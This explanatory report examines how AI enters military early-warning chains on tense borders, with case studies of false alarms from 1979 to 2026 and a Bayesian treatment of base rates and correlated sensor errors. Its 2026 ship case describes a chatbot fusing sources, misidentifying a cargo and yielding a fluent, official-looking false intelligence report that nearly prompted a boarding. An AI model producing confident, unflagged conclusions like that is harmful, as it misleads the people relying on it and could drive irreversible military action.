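# AI in early warning on contested borders: false alarms, human override and the time to decide

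## How does early warning work, and where does AI enter it?

Early warning means detecting and reporting signs of an attack soon enough for someone to respond. The United States built its first large early-warning network in the 1950s, using radars to detect Soviet bombers, and in 1970 it added satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines. The last two satellites of that first family left service only in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). States on contested borders use their own combinations of radars, cameras, drones and listening posts, and in each state a chain of people must work out whether an attack has begun.

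Artificial intelligence is now entering that chain. It could remove false alarms, which are reports of an attack or hostile act that is not happening, or produce new ones. It could also lengthen or shorten decision time, which is the part of the warning period left after allowing for detection, assessment, communication and carrying out an order. Much also depends on whether people try to overrule a machine and how quickly they can do so.

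Governments keep most details of their early-warning systems secret. The fullest public account of how a warning passes through such a system comes from a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy under freedom-of-information law. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines it in detail (NUDET means nuclear detonation). Much of the equipment may have changed since 2011, but Hayes judges that the basic design still holds.

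### One alert, step by step

An infrared satellite detects a missile launch as a sudden bright spot on the ground, and its sensor has to pick out the missile's exhaust from a background that includes aurora, solar glare and interference. The sensor can miss a launch or report one that never happened. Adjusting its sensitivity cannot fix both problems, because a setting that catches fainter exhaust also catches more forest fires and jet afterburners. Strategic Command states in its instruction that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never bring it to zero.

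Software then joins successive detections into a track, calculates where the object came from and where it will land, and compares the result with known missiles. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) says that preset thresholds at this stage, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path, automatically trigger the alert procedure. The typical error at this stage is mislabeling the object, since a test rocket, a satellite launch and a missile aimed at a city all begin with a bright plume. Most real launches threaten nobody. Hayes reports that the crews who run the American warning satellites at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado normally count six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift.

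The next step is sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one picture. In the United States, according to Saltini and colleagues, an alert goes to the command centres only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Under a stricter rule, called dual phenomenology, the two systems must work on different physical principles, usually infrared light and radar, and must agree before anyone believes the warning. Something that causes a false alarm in one sensor seldom causes one in the other. Sunlight on a cloud, for example, may resemble exhaust in an infrared image, but it gives no radar track of a missile. If each sensor raised a false alarm in one hour out of every thousand, and for unrelated reasons, both would do so in the same hour about once in a million hours, or 114 years.

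That arithmetic does not hold when the sensors err for related reasons. Two infrared satellites that observe one spot from different angles locate a plume better, but the same heat source could cause a false detection in both. A radar and a satellite are no longer independent if their data run through the same faulty computer. Fusion can also go wrong when one missile is given two track numbers and appears to be two.

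Officers at the Missile Warning Center then check whether the data are real or false and pass on the worst case, noting anything they know to be wrong. For North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, makes the formal assessment; elsewhere, the regional commander does. To guard against simple slips at this step, crews who report short-range missiles in peacetime must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a report goes out. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce that to one, which weakens the safeguard when a mistaken report would do the most harm.

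Subtler errors come from how people treat machines. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine fails to flag. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. An officer who spots a mistake still needs time to stop the response the alert has set in motion. Override latency is the time from the machine's alert or recommendation to the moment a person has cancelled or changed the response.

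The assessment then goes up to political leaders, who confer with their commanders. Much of what they see comes from decision-support systems, software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person formally makes the decision. Leaders face the most pressure under launch on warning, a policy of retaliating as soon as sensors detect an attack, before it lands. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, estimates that an American president might have less than 20 minutes. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) notes that France has no such policy, and that China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover a mistake. Leaders can misjudge a warning by acting on a false one or dismissing a true one.

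The last step is the order. Saltini and colleagues describe software that composes an authenticated message once a person has decided, and networks with several routes in case an attack destroys some of them. Even so, an order may fail to arrive, or its cancellation may arrive after the crew has fired. On most days at a border, the order is for something much smaller than a nuclear strike, such as sending up fighters or moving troops out of barracks, and a local commander may give it without consulting the capital.

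### Warning of a missile and warning of a war

Everything in that chain concerns tactical warning, which comes when a missile or an aircraft is already on its way. Indications and warning means inferring from troop movements, radio traffic and other signals that an attack is being prepared. The term "strategic warning" is used for both. Strategic Command's instruction defines it as notice that hostilities may be imminent, given anywhere from minutes to days or longer ahead and probably drawn from intelligence sources, while Saltini and colleagues use it for the detection of missiles in flight. Herbert Lin, who reviewed Hayes's analysis, distinguished the two kinds of warning by timescale, with minutes to tens of minutes for tactical warning and at least hours and days for warning from broader indicators.

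The deeper difference is that a computer can work out where a ballistic missile will land from its speed and direction once its engine stops, but no sensor can observe an intention. In May 2024, days after Taiwan's President Lai Ching-te took office, China held exercises around the island, and Taiwan reported the aircraft and ships. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, says the same movements could have meant political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for conflict. Sharper pictures of the ships would not have shown which it was, because a force that means to attack makes many of the same preparations as one that means only to frighten, and its leaders may not yet have decided which it will do. An attacker also has good reason to make the preparations look like an exercise.

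SIPRI distinguishes between puzzles, which call for collating and interpreting data, and mysteries, such as a rival's resolve. AI is good at puzzles and much weaker at mysteries.

### What AI does at each step

Missile-warning systems have long relied on rules that engineers wrote, of the form "if the heat exceeds this level and the path is ballistic, raise an alert". In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) count this as rule-based AI, whose output goes to human operators for validation. In machine learning, engineers instead feed a program many examples, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until it sorts them well. Nobody writes the rule, and often nobody can read it afterwards. Like the older systems, which Mishra and Reiner describe as deterministic, many trained classifiers always give the same output for the same input.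 But with machine learning, planners lose the ability to trace an alert back to a rule and ask whether the rule was sensible.

Machine learning has already reached the first steps of the warning chain. On 23 September 2025 the US Space Force accepted into operation FORGE, a new ground system for satellite warning data. Space Operations Command said the system improved speed and accuracy. *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025) quotes an executive of SciTec, the developer, as saying that FORGE has AI and machine learning "throughout the stack" and detects stealthier threats sooner. This is the company's description of its own product, and greater sensitivity could mean more false alarms unless classification improves by as much.

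Finding objects in imagery matters more for indications and warning, where someone has to count tanks and ships. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known effort of this kind, finds objects in drone and satellite footage. Military leaders say Maven saves a lot of time, though the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, cautions that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

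It is less clear whether tools that classify tracks are in use. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge* mentions an application that would help warning crews instantly identify the type of missile they are tracking, but only as an example of what could exist. Agahi also highlights anomaly detection, in which a program learns the normal pattern of readings and flags departures from it. This could expose a faulty sensor before anyone mistakes its output for an attack.

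NORAD has had a data-fusion tool named Pathfinder since at least 2021. It combines data from more than 300 sensors that used to be in separate systems. A far more ambitious design exists only as a request to industry. In *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon wants software to merge live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into alerts with a confidence score. The alerts should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. They would serve analysts who take part in each decision, people who only supervise, and fully automated workflows.

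Language models enter further up the warning chain, where officers read reports instead of sensor data. A model can condense hundreds of messages into a page, but it can also leave out an important qualification. The Pentagon has rolled out a general-purpose AI platform across the department, which an official at Space Systems Command likened to the word processor that comes with a computer. The platform's availability does not show that warning centres rely on it.

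SIPRI sorts decision support by function: descriptive systems organise data, predictive systems anticipate events, and prescriptive systems propose a course of action. USSPACECOM, the American space command, has used AI to generate proposals in a planning trial, with staff officers and AI tools in the same room. In SIPRI's view, even software that recommends nothing can steer a leader towards escalation through the layout and wording of its display.

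TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that some US officers hope AI will help orders arrive quickly and securely, with humans in or at least on the loop. A person in the loop must approve an action, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene. Strategic Command has publicly committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" makes this commitment broad, because almost every step of the warning chain informs that decision.

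### Four sources of false alarm

Faulty equipment can produce a warning when nothing is in the sky, and the natural safeguard is a second, independent sensor. In a misclassification, the sensor detects something real, but the software or the operator misidentifies it, as when Soviet satellites in 1983 registered sunlight on clouds as missiles. Machine learning can help most with misclassification, provided that its training examples include unusual cases. They may not, since Higgins points to the lack of real-world data from nuclear conflict, and records of unusual light effects are scarce too.

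Human error can cause a false alarm even when no unusual light has misled a sensor. An operator may release a report by accident or mistake an exercise for a real event, and a better detector does nothing to prevent either error.

False alarms also occur when someone misreads the purpose of real activity. Every sensor works and every label is right, but the division has left its barracks for a drill, or the rocket carries a scientific instrument. A second sensor can make matters worse, because confirming the movement makes the mistaken interpretation more convincing. Information from outside the sensors helps, such as advance notice of an exercise or a call to the other side's headquarters. If AI filters out false alarms caused by broken sensors and mislabelled objects, misread purposes will account for a growing share of those that still reach leaders.

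All four have many chances to occur. The share of real attacks among the events a warning system examines, called the base rate, is close to zero even on a hostile border.

### What a tense border changes

The American warning chain was developed to detect bombers and missiles crossing an ocean or the pole. Missiles fired between neighbouring countries can arrive much sooner. SIPRI notes that short flight times between India and Pakistan leave less time to decide and add to the pressure to respond to a perceived attack. They also make it harder to confirm an attack with two different kinds of sensor (dual phenomenology), because the second sensor needs time to detect the missile.

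US forces abroad have met the same problem. For short-range missiles, their commanders adopted what the 2011 instruction calls "assured" warning, in which crews report as fast as they can and accept more false reports. This is sensible when a report usually leads soldiers to take shelter, but dangerous if the same report can set off a counter-strike. Hayes worries that false reports could spread from regional to strategic networks, because the two share satellites and ground stations. Errors that loosely linked regional commands once contained could now reach the centre in seconds.

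The weapons are ambiguous as well. Russia's Iskander system, an example SIPRI gives, launches missiles that may carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Even a classifier that always identified the missile correctly could not determine which kind of warhead it carried. Command networks can also serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a strike on a shared radar may look like an attempt to blind the nuclear force. This ambiguity can lead to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through steps that nobody took in order to widen it. It also weakens crisis stability, a situation in which neither side gains enough from striking first to be tempted to do so in a crisis. A state that fears losing a small arsenal on the ground has a motive for pre-emption, which means striking first in the belief that the other side is about to attack, and a false alarm can create that belief.

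Finally, incidents are frequent. Drones stray over the line, patrols clash and ships shadow each other. These incidents give crews practice and give engineers data that can train a model to discount routine incursions. But an attacker could disguise the start of a war as routine incidents. And after a deadly clash, officers expect worse and read ambiguous signs as further escalation.

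## How were past false alarms caught?

No government is publicly known to have launched a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm. But several alarms led fighters to take off or bomber crews to start their engines, and the reasons they went no further matter for judging AI. If alert officers stopped them, AI that hurries those officers weakens the main safeguard. AI that combines data from more sensors may strengthen the safeguard if it was a second sensor that stopped them, provided the sensors stay independent.

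### NORAD's computers, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed hundreds of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, traces the alarm to software that NORAD was using to test its computers. The software simulated a Soviet attack, which somehow passed into the live warning display. The press heard that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

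The satellites and radars that would have detected a real attack had detected nothing, which showed that the alarm was false. According to press reports at the time, the alarm lasted about six minutes. By then, ten fighters were in the air, along with the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the defense secretary was aboard.

It is less certain how far up the warning travelled. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at 3 a.m. warning of 250 missiles. In Gates's account, a second call raised the number to 2,200, and Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems saw no launches. UPI (2019) also places the alarm at 3 a.m., but the political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits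 of Safety* (1993), puts it at 8:50 a.m., which is hard to reconcile with Gates's account. William Odom, the assistant who supposedly made the calls, left notes that also raise doubts about them. The National Security Archive later quoted Odom as having monitored the Pentagon's warning call of June 1980 and found it "eerie", so Brzezinski may have confused the two alarms.

That second alarm came on 3 June 1980, when the other command centres received messages from NORAD that two submarine-launched missiles were on their way, and then that 200 were. NORAD's computer sent such messages routinely, normally with "000" in the space for the number of missiles. A 46-cent circuit had failed, according to the Pentagon, and some of the zeros became twos. The Pentagon also blamed the design of the messages.

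The satellites and radars again showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off further action within minutes. Strategic Air Command had already sent crews to their bombers and tankers with orders to start the engines. The Pacific Command's airborne command post had taken off, for reasons that remain unclear. The president's command plane had taxied into position but stayed on the ground.

The error returned three days later, while NORAD was running its computers to find the cause. A White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), reports that some bomber crews started their engines again. But the president's plane did not move, and officers, who had evidently learned from the first alarm, dealt with this one without convening a threat assessment conference as they had on 3 June. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could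 not get the suspect circuit to fail again in tests. Brown thought an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alert, but he trusted the "human safeguards", meaning the people who read the data, and saw no chance that they would let anything irretrievable happen.

### Sunlight in 1983 and a science rocket in 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds, in an alignment with a satellite's view that its designers had not foreseen. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm to his superiors within about five minutes. In interviews years later, he gave several reasons: nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the operators watching the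 satellite's images could see no exhaust plume. Ground radars had detected nothing either, but a real missile would not yet have climbed above the horizon. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that it was 23 minutes before he could be sure. Meanwhile, the alert had automatically gone up the chain of command, though there is no public evidence that any forces moved.

Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war is disputed. The case that he did rests on how tense Moscow was at the time. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, had told the KGB in a 1981 speech that its main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018). In 1990, an American intelligence review board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations on a "hair trigger" in 1983 (The World, *Declassified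 document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015).

Russia's mission to the United Nations took the opposite view in 2006, stating that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would even consider using nuclear weapons on data from a single system, and that radars and other sources would have had to confirm the attack. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, has also doubted that the Soviet command would have launched on satellite data alone. The official statement is self-serving, but the documents about Soviet fears do not refute it. They show that leaders expected an attack, but not that they would have responded to this warning before the radars could report. Petrov's superiors would still have had some minutes to find out whether the attack was real, whatever he had told them.

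On 25 January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar detected a real rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Scientists had launched it from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the notice never reached the radar crews. By the usual account, it took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading away from Russia. By then, the alert had activated the briefcase through which President Boris Yeltsin could authorise a nuclear strike. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used it for the first time.

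Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, called the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms negotiator, argued in 1997 that the danger was much smaller and that the warning system had worked as it should. Some Russians suspected Yeltsin of dramatising the episode to draw attention from the war in Chechnya. The physicist Geoffrey Forden pointed to Russia's satellites, which could show that no missiles had left the American silo fields. Yeltsin's open nuclear briefcase gave him the means to order a strike, but no one has produced evidence that he came close to ordering one.

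### Hawaii, 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile that included the words "This is not a drill." The US Federal Communications Commission investigated and found that the alert had been sent during a drill. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency had phoned the day shift, pretending to be the military, and played a recording that contained both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill." The officer at the alert terminal, unlike the others, did not understand that it was a drill, and he clicked yes when the software prompted him to confirm the alert.

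The agency knew of its mistake almost immediately, and within about three minutes Pacific Command had confirmed that there was no missile. The correction reached phones 38 minutes after the alert, by which time people had sheltered in bathtubs and storm drains. Staff could stop further transmissions quickly, but they had no prepared message for a false alarm and lost time working out how to send one. The case is relevant to the military ones because it shows the time needed to recognise an error separately from the override latency, which was more than ten times as long. Mistaken public alerts in Seoul and Taiwan have since raised similar problems.

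### The Chinese ship, 2026

The most recent case became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. CNN could not establish what the cargo really was.

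Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) summarizes CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence on the ship's manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. CNN could not tell whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool.

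Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two sources said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered how the analyst had produced the report and called the operation off. Nobody has said publicly what prompted them to look, or how many people had read the report before them. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", but that is a judgment about how China would have responded, and a boarding might instead have ended in a diplomatic protest.

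The military has neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP, according to the AFP article The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A defense official told Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, only that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged plans. These articles all repeat CNN's reporting, so together they are no stronger evidence than CNN's anonymous sources.

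A formal inquiry could establish more facts. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence on 19 September, in a letter distributed by Targeted News Service. According to a newsletter reposted by Sommer (2026), they asked for inspectors general to investigate this episode and any others not yet public.

| Case | What the system reported | Cause | Evidence against it | Time to catch it | Already in motion |
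|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | Hundreds of Soviet missiles | Simulated attack on the live display | Satellites and radars saw nothing | About 6 minutes | Ten fighters and the president's command plane in the air |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200 submarine missiles | Failed chip, poor message design | Satellites and radars saw nothing | Minutes | Bomber engines running, Pacific command plane in the air |
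| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight on clouds | Too few missiles, no visible plume, later no radar track | 5 minutes to judge, 23 to be sure | Alert sent up the chain, no known movement of forces |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Possible submarine missile | Launch notice never reached radar crews | Path led away from Russia | About 8 minutes | President's nuclear briefcase active |
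| Hawaii, January 2018 | Missile heading for Hawaii | Officer took a drill for an attack | Pacific Command saw no missile | About 3 minutes, 38 to correct | Public taking shelter |
| Chinese ship, spring 2026 | Nuclear weapons components aboard | Chatbot misidentified the cargo | Closer look at the underlying intelligence | Unknown, shortly before the operation | Aircraft in the air, boarding party preparing |

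### Was it human judgment?

Brown told Carter that people are the safeguard, and that has become the common lesson of these stories. It fits Petrov best. In the two NORAD alarms, good judgment mostly meant checking whether the satellites and radars had detected anything. If a fault had put the same false missiles into the satellite data, equally sensible officers would have had much less reason to doubt the warning. The officers deserve credit for checking before they did anything irreversible, but they could do so only because a second sensor had been built.

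People also started some of these alarms or passed them on. One officer in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack, though his colleagues recognised it as a drill, and in 2026 aircraft took off after readers failed to catch the false report. Air-defence crews who shot down airliners by mistake were also using their judgment. Petrov's reasoning would have failed against a small strike meant to kill the leadership, because he took the launch of only five missiles as a sign that the alarm was false.

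Spare minutes helped, though how much depended on the weapon. According to the Archive, the American network of the 1970s got 25 to 30 minutes of warning from satellites watching for missile launches, and three to seven minutes from radars watching for submarine launches off the coast. A six-minute check like the one in 1979 fits easily into the longer period but uses up nearly all of the shorter one. Neighbours with short-range missiles have warning times closer to the shorter one. In the ship case, preparing to board the vessel took far longer than a missile's flight, but the check still came at the last moment because the extra time didn't help while nobody doubted the report.

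Calm politics only partly explains why past false alarms were caught. Only the 1995 alarm came at a time of friendly relations. The Soviet Union was in Afghanistan by June 1980, September 1983 was one of the worst months of the late Cold War, and people in Hawaii had spent the year before their alarm worrying about North Korean missiles. But in each of the nuclear cases, no mobilisation or ultimatum had preceded the alleged attack, which gave officers a reason to distrust their screens. They would not have that reason during a border clash. Sagan worried that if the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation, more nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

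Where they existed, second sensors therefore have the strongest claim to having caught the false alarms. Radar can be used to check a satellite's missile warning, but neither can show what is in a cargo hold, so the only check on the ship report was to go back to the analyst's source material. The report's format made that less likely. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the standard layout apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, and that the military has no single standard for verifying what AI generates. The strange run of twos on a screen in 1980 at least looked like a fault, unlike a fluent report with the usual headings.

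Better software would have helped in some of these cases. A few lines of ordinary code comparing NORAD's outgoing missile count with the sensors' count could have blocked the false messages of June 1980. A classifier that recognised sunlit cloud might have prevented the alarm Petrov faced. But a better detector would not have helped with the Norwegian rocket, because Norway's letter about the launch never reached the radar crews.

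### The alarms nobody hears about

These six cases are a poor sample of false alarms because they include only errors that someone caught and someone later disclosed.

Most of the false alarms that people caught have been kept secret. The two false alerts of June 1980 followed another on 28 May, which the public learned of only when the government declassified a memo from Brown to Carter. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in October 1980 that NORAD had handled 147 false alarms in 18 months serious enough for officers to assess whether they were an attack. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them was disturbing. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of nuclear alert policy, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued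 after 1980 without triggering alert measures.

Alarms that nobody caught are harder still to find. If a patrol fires at an intruder who was never there and the other side fires back, both armies will probably record a clash, and each will blame the other. An officer who acted on a false report has little reason to look for the error afterwards. Few people would be left to record a false alarm that led to a nuclear war, so a list of nuclear false alarms will only ever include those that did not.

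The record is also uneven across countries. Americans can request government documents, and Soviet officers gave interviews after their state collapsed. No comparable sources exist for China, North Korea, India or Pakistan. The missile that India accidentally fired in 2022 became known because it landed in Pakistan, where the authorities could display the wreckage.

Undisclosed alarms mean that false alarms are more frequent than the famous cases suggest, and that crews dismiss a larger share of them without trouble. Neither fact shows how likely the next serious alarm is to end badly. A nuclear launch was at least conceivable in four alarms: November 1979, 3 June 1980, 1983 and 1995. If each had carried a one-in-two chance of a launch, all four would still have ended safely one time in 16 (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). Four safe outcomes therefore make a risk that high unlikely, but they are too few to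 distinguish a risk of 10 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. The 147 lesser alarms narrow the range only if they resembled the serious ones, and most of them probably did not.

### Normal accidents or resilient systems?

With so little data, people interpret the record using their theories of how organisations fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies are bound to have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that small faults can combine in ways nobody planned for, and tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too fast for anyone to intervene. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

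Sagan applied this to nuclear weapons and found that the NORAD alarms fit it well. A test meant to make the computers more reliable produced the 1979 alarm, and routine messages between command centres carried the 1980 error. Sagan thought that extra safeguards could backfire by adding complexity and encouraging each person to assume that someone else had checked. He also doubted that the military learned as much as it should. Officials blamed a tape or a cheap chip, and so avoided asking why one chip could lead bomber crews across the country to start their engines.

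Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and concluded, more hopefully, that organisations can run hazardous technology with very few accidents if their leaders put safety first, build in redundancy, train constantly and let people close to the problem act on what they see. Much in the warning record supports this view. At least one safeguard worked in every known false alarm. Commanders could reverse the early responses, such as starting engines, and crews responded less drastically in June 1980 than in November 1979.

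The two sides disagree mainly about what a near miss shows. The Berkeley school sees it as a test that the system passed, while Sagan sees it as a sample of the failures that might one day coincide. The record supports the Berkeley school on one point, since these systems have coped well when a single part failed. There is much less evidence of how they would handle several failures at once, or errors that reach two sensors through the same computer, because no known alarm has tested them hard in either way.

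No known false alarm has tested what happens when two countries that fear attack react to each other's alerts. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert, respond in kind and start a chain reaction. An official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. A precaution that one side can reverse, such as launching a command plane or moving troops out of barracks, can look like preparation for an attack from across the border.

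Perrow's two properties are also useful for examining how AI affects a warning chain. Software that compares sensors and flags disagreements can leave the coupling loose, because people still have to act on what it finds. The chatbot in the ship case tightened the coupling, because one analyst with two prompts did work that might otherwise have passed through several people, any of whom could have raised questions about the cargo. Ornedo reports that one of CNN's sources said AI lets people reach a bad idea faster.

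## Why can an accurate detector still be wrong most of the time?

Almost every attack warning a crew receives in peacetime is false. A much more accurate detector would not change this, because real attacks are so rare that even a tiny error rate on harmless events produces more false alarms than real ones. How much officers should trust an alarm depends on both the quality of the detector and how likely an attack was beforehand.

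### Hits, misses and the threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar work in the Second World War, describes the ways a detector can be right or wrong. During an attack, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. When there is no attack, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) traces misses and false alarms to overlapping evidence. Most missile plumes look brighter than most sunlit clouds, but the brightest clouds look brighter than the faintest plumes. Someone has to choose a threshold, the amount of evidence at which the alarm sounds, and some events will fall on the wrong side of it.

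Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more real cases but also causes more false alarms. Suppose a radiologist orders more tests whenever the chance of breast cancer exceeds 5 per cent. She finds 80 of every 100 cancers, but also orders tests for 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2 per cent might raise those figures to 95 and 50, with the same X-rays and the same skill.

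A detector's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots its hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. Changing the threshold moves the detector along this curve, while better evidence, or better use of it, raises the whole curve. A manufacturer that reports only a fall in false alarms has not shown that its software is better, because the software might simply be missing more attacks.

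### From the alarm to the attack

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that set off the alarm. Officers in a command centre need a different figure, the share of alarms that are real attacks. Bayes' rule connects the two:

*odds of attack after the alarm = odds of attack before the alarm × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)*

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more likely the alarm is to sound for an attack than for a harmless event.

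In an illustrative case, a satellite detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and flags 0.1 per cent of harmless events, and one event in a million is an attack. Among a million events, the detector will almost certainly flag the one attack, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless events, so the chance that an alarm is a real attack is only about 0.1 per cent. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. It is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, so an alarm raises the odds of an attack from about 1 in 1,000,000 to about 990 in 1,000,000.

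If a crisis raises the base rate to one in a thousand, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 999, and the alarm raises them to 990 to 999. An alarm from the same detector is now right about half the time. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Petrov gave the 1983 alarm about even odds of being real, though he reported it as false.

Real warning satellites come close to the peacetime example. Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that American infrared satellites produce about 1,200 false alarms for each real missile launch. Most real launches are not attacks. Officers escalate few such signals. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to a study of accidental nuclear war, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler report that from 1977 to 1983 American officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year over a first sign of missiles. No more than two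 a year led to a threat assessment conference, the next level up.

Developers of security software met the same problem when they tried to detect intruders in computer networks, as Stefan Axelsson described in 2000. Erbacher (2022) found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that most machine-learning detectors still flagged about one harmless event in 100, and that few came near one in 1,000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a detector of malicious commands raised far more false alarms than its developers expected when they ran it on live data from many clients. They traced the excess to the base rate.

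Security companies can estimate the base rate by counting attacks. For a nuclear attack there is so little evidence that *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that estimates may be fuzzy. This matters because an officer who puts the base rate at one in 10,000 should give the satellite alarm a 9 per cent chance of being real, while a colleague who puts it at one in a million should give it 0.1 per cent.

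### When two sensors make the same mistake

A radar that catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless events has a likelihood ratio of 99. If it is used alongside the satellite and the two sensors' errors are unrelated, their likelihood ratios multiply. Only about ten of the satellite's 1,000 false alarms would then also set off the radar, so when both sensors report an attack, the peacetime chance that it is real rises to about 9 per cent.

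Suppose instead that the radar repeats half of the satellite's false alarms. Both systems would then report about 500 false attacks for each real one, so when they agree, the chance that an attack is real is about 0.2 per cent. The radar's overall error rate could still be 1 per cent, so testing the radar alone would not reveal the problem.

| Chance that an alarm is a real attack (illustrative) | Peacetime, one event in a million | Crisis, one event in a thousand |
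|---|---|---|
| Satellite alone | 0.1% | 50% |
| Satellite and radar, unrelated errors | 9% | 99% |
| Satellite and radar, radar repeats half the false alarms | 0.2% | 66% |

Machine learning can cause sensors that work on different physical principles to make the same errors. If engineers train the satellite and radar classifiers on examples from one simulation, or on labels from one older system, both can learn the same mistakes. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of image classifier on the same pictures. Two convolutional networks, a common design for images, tended to fail on the same pictures, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of other designs. Using different designs therefore offers some protection even when the training data are the same.

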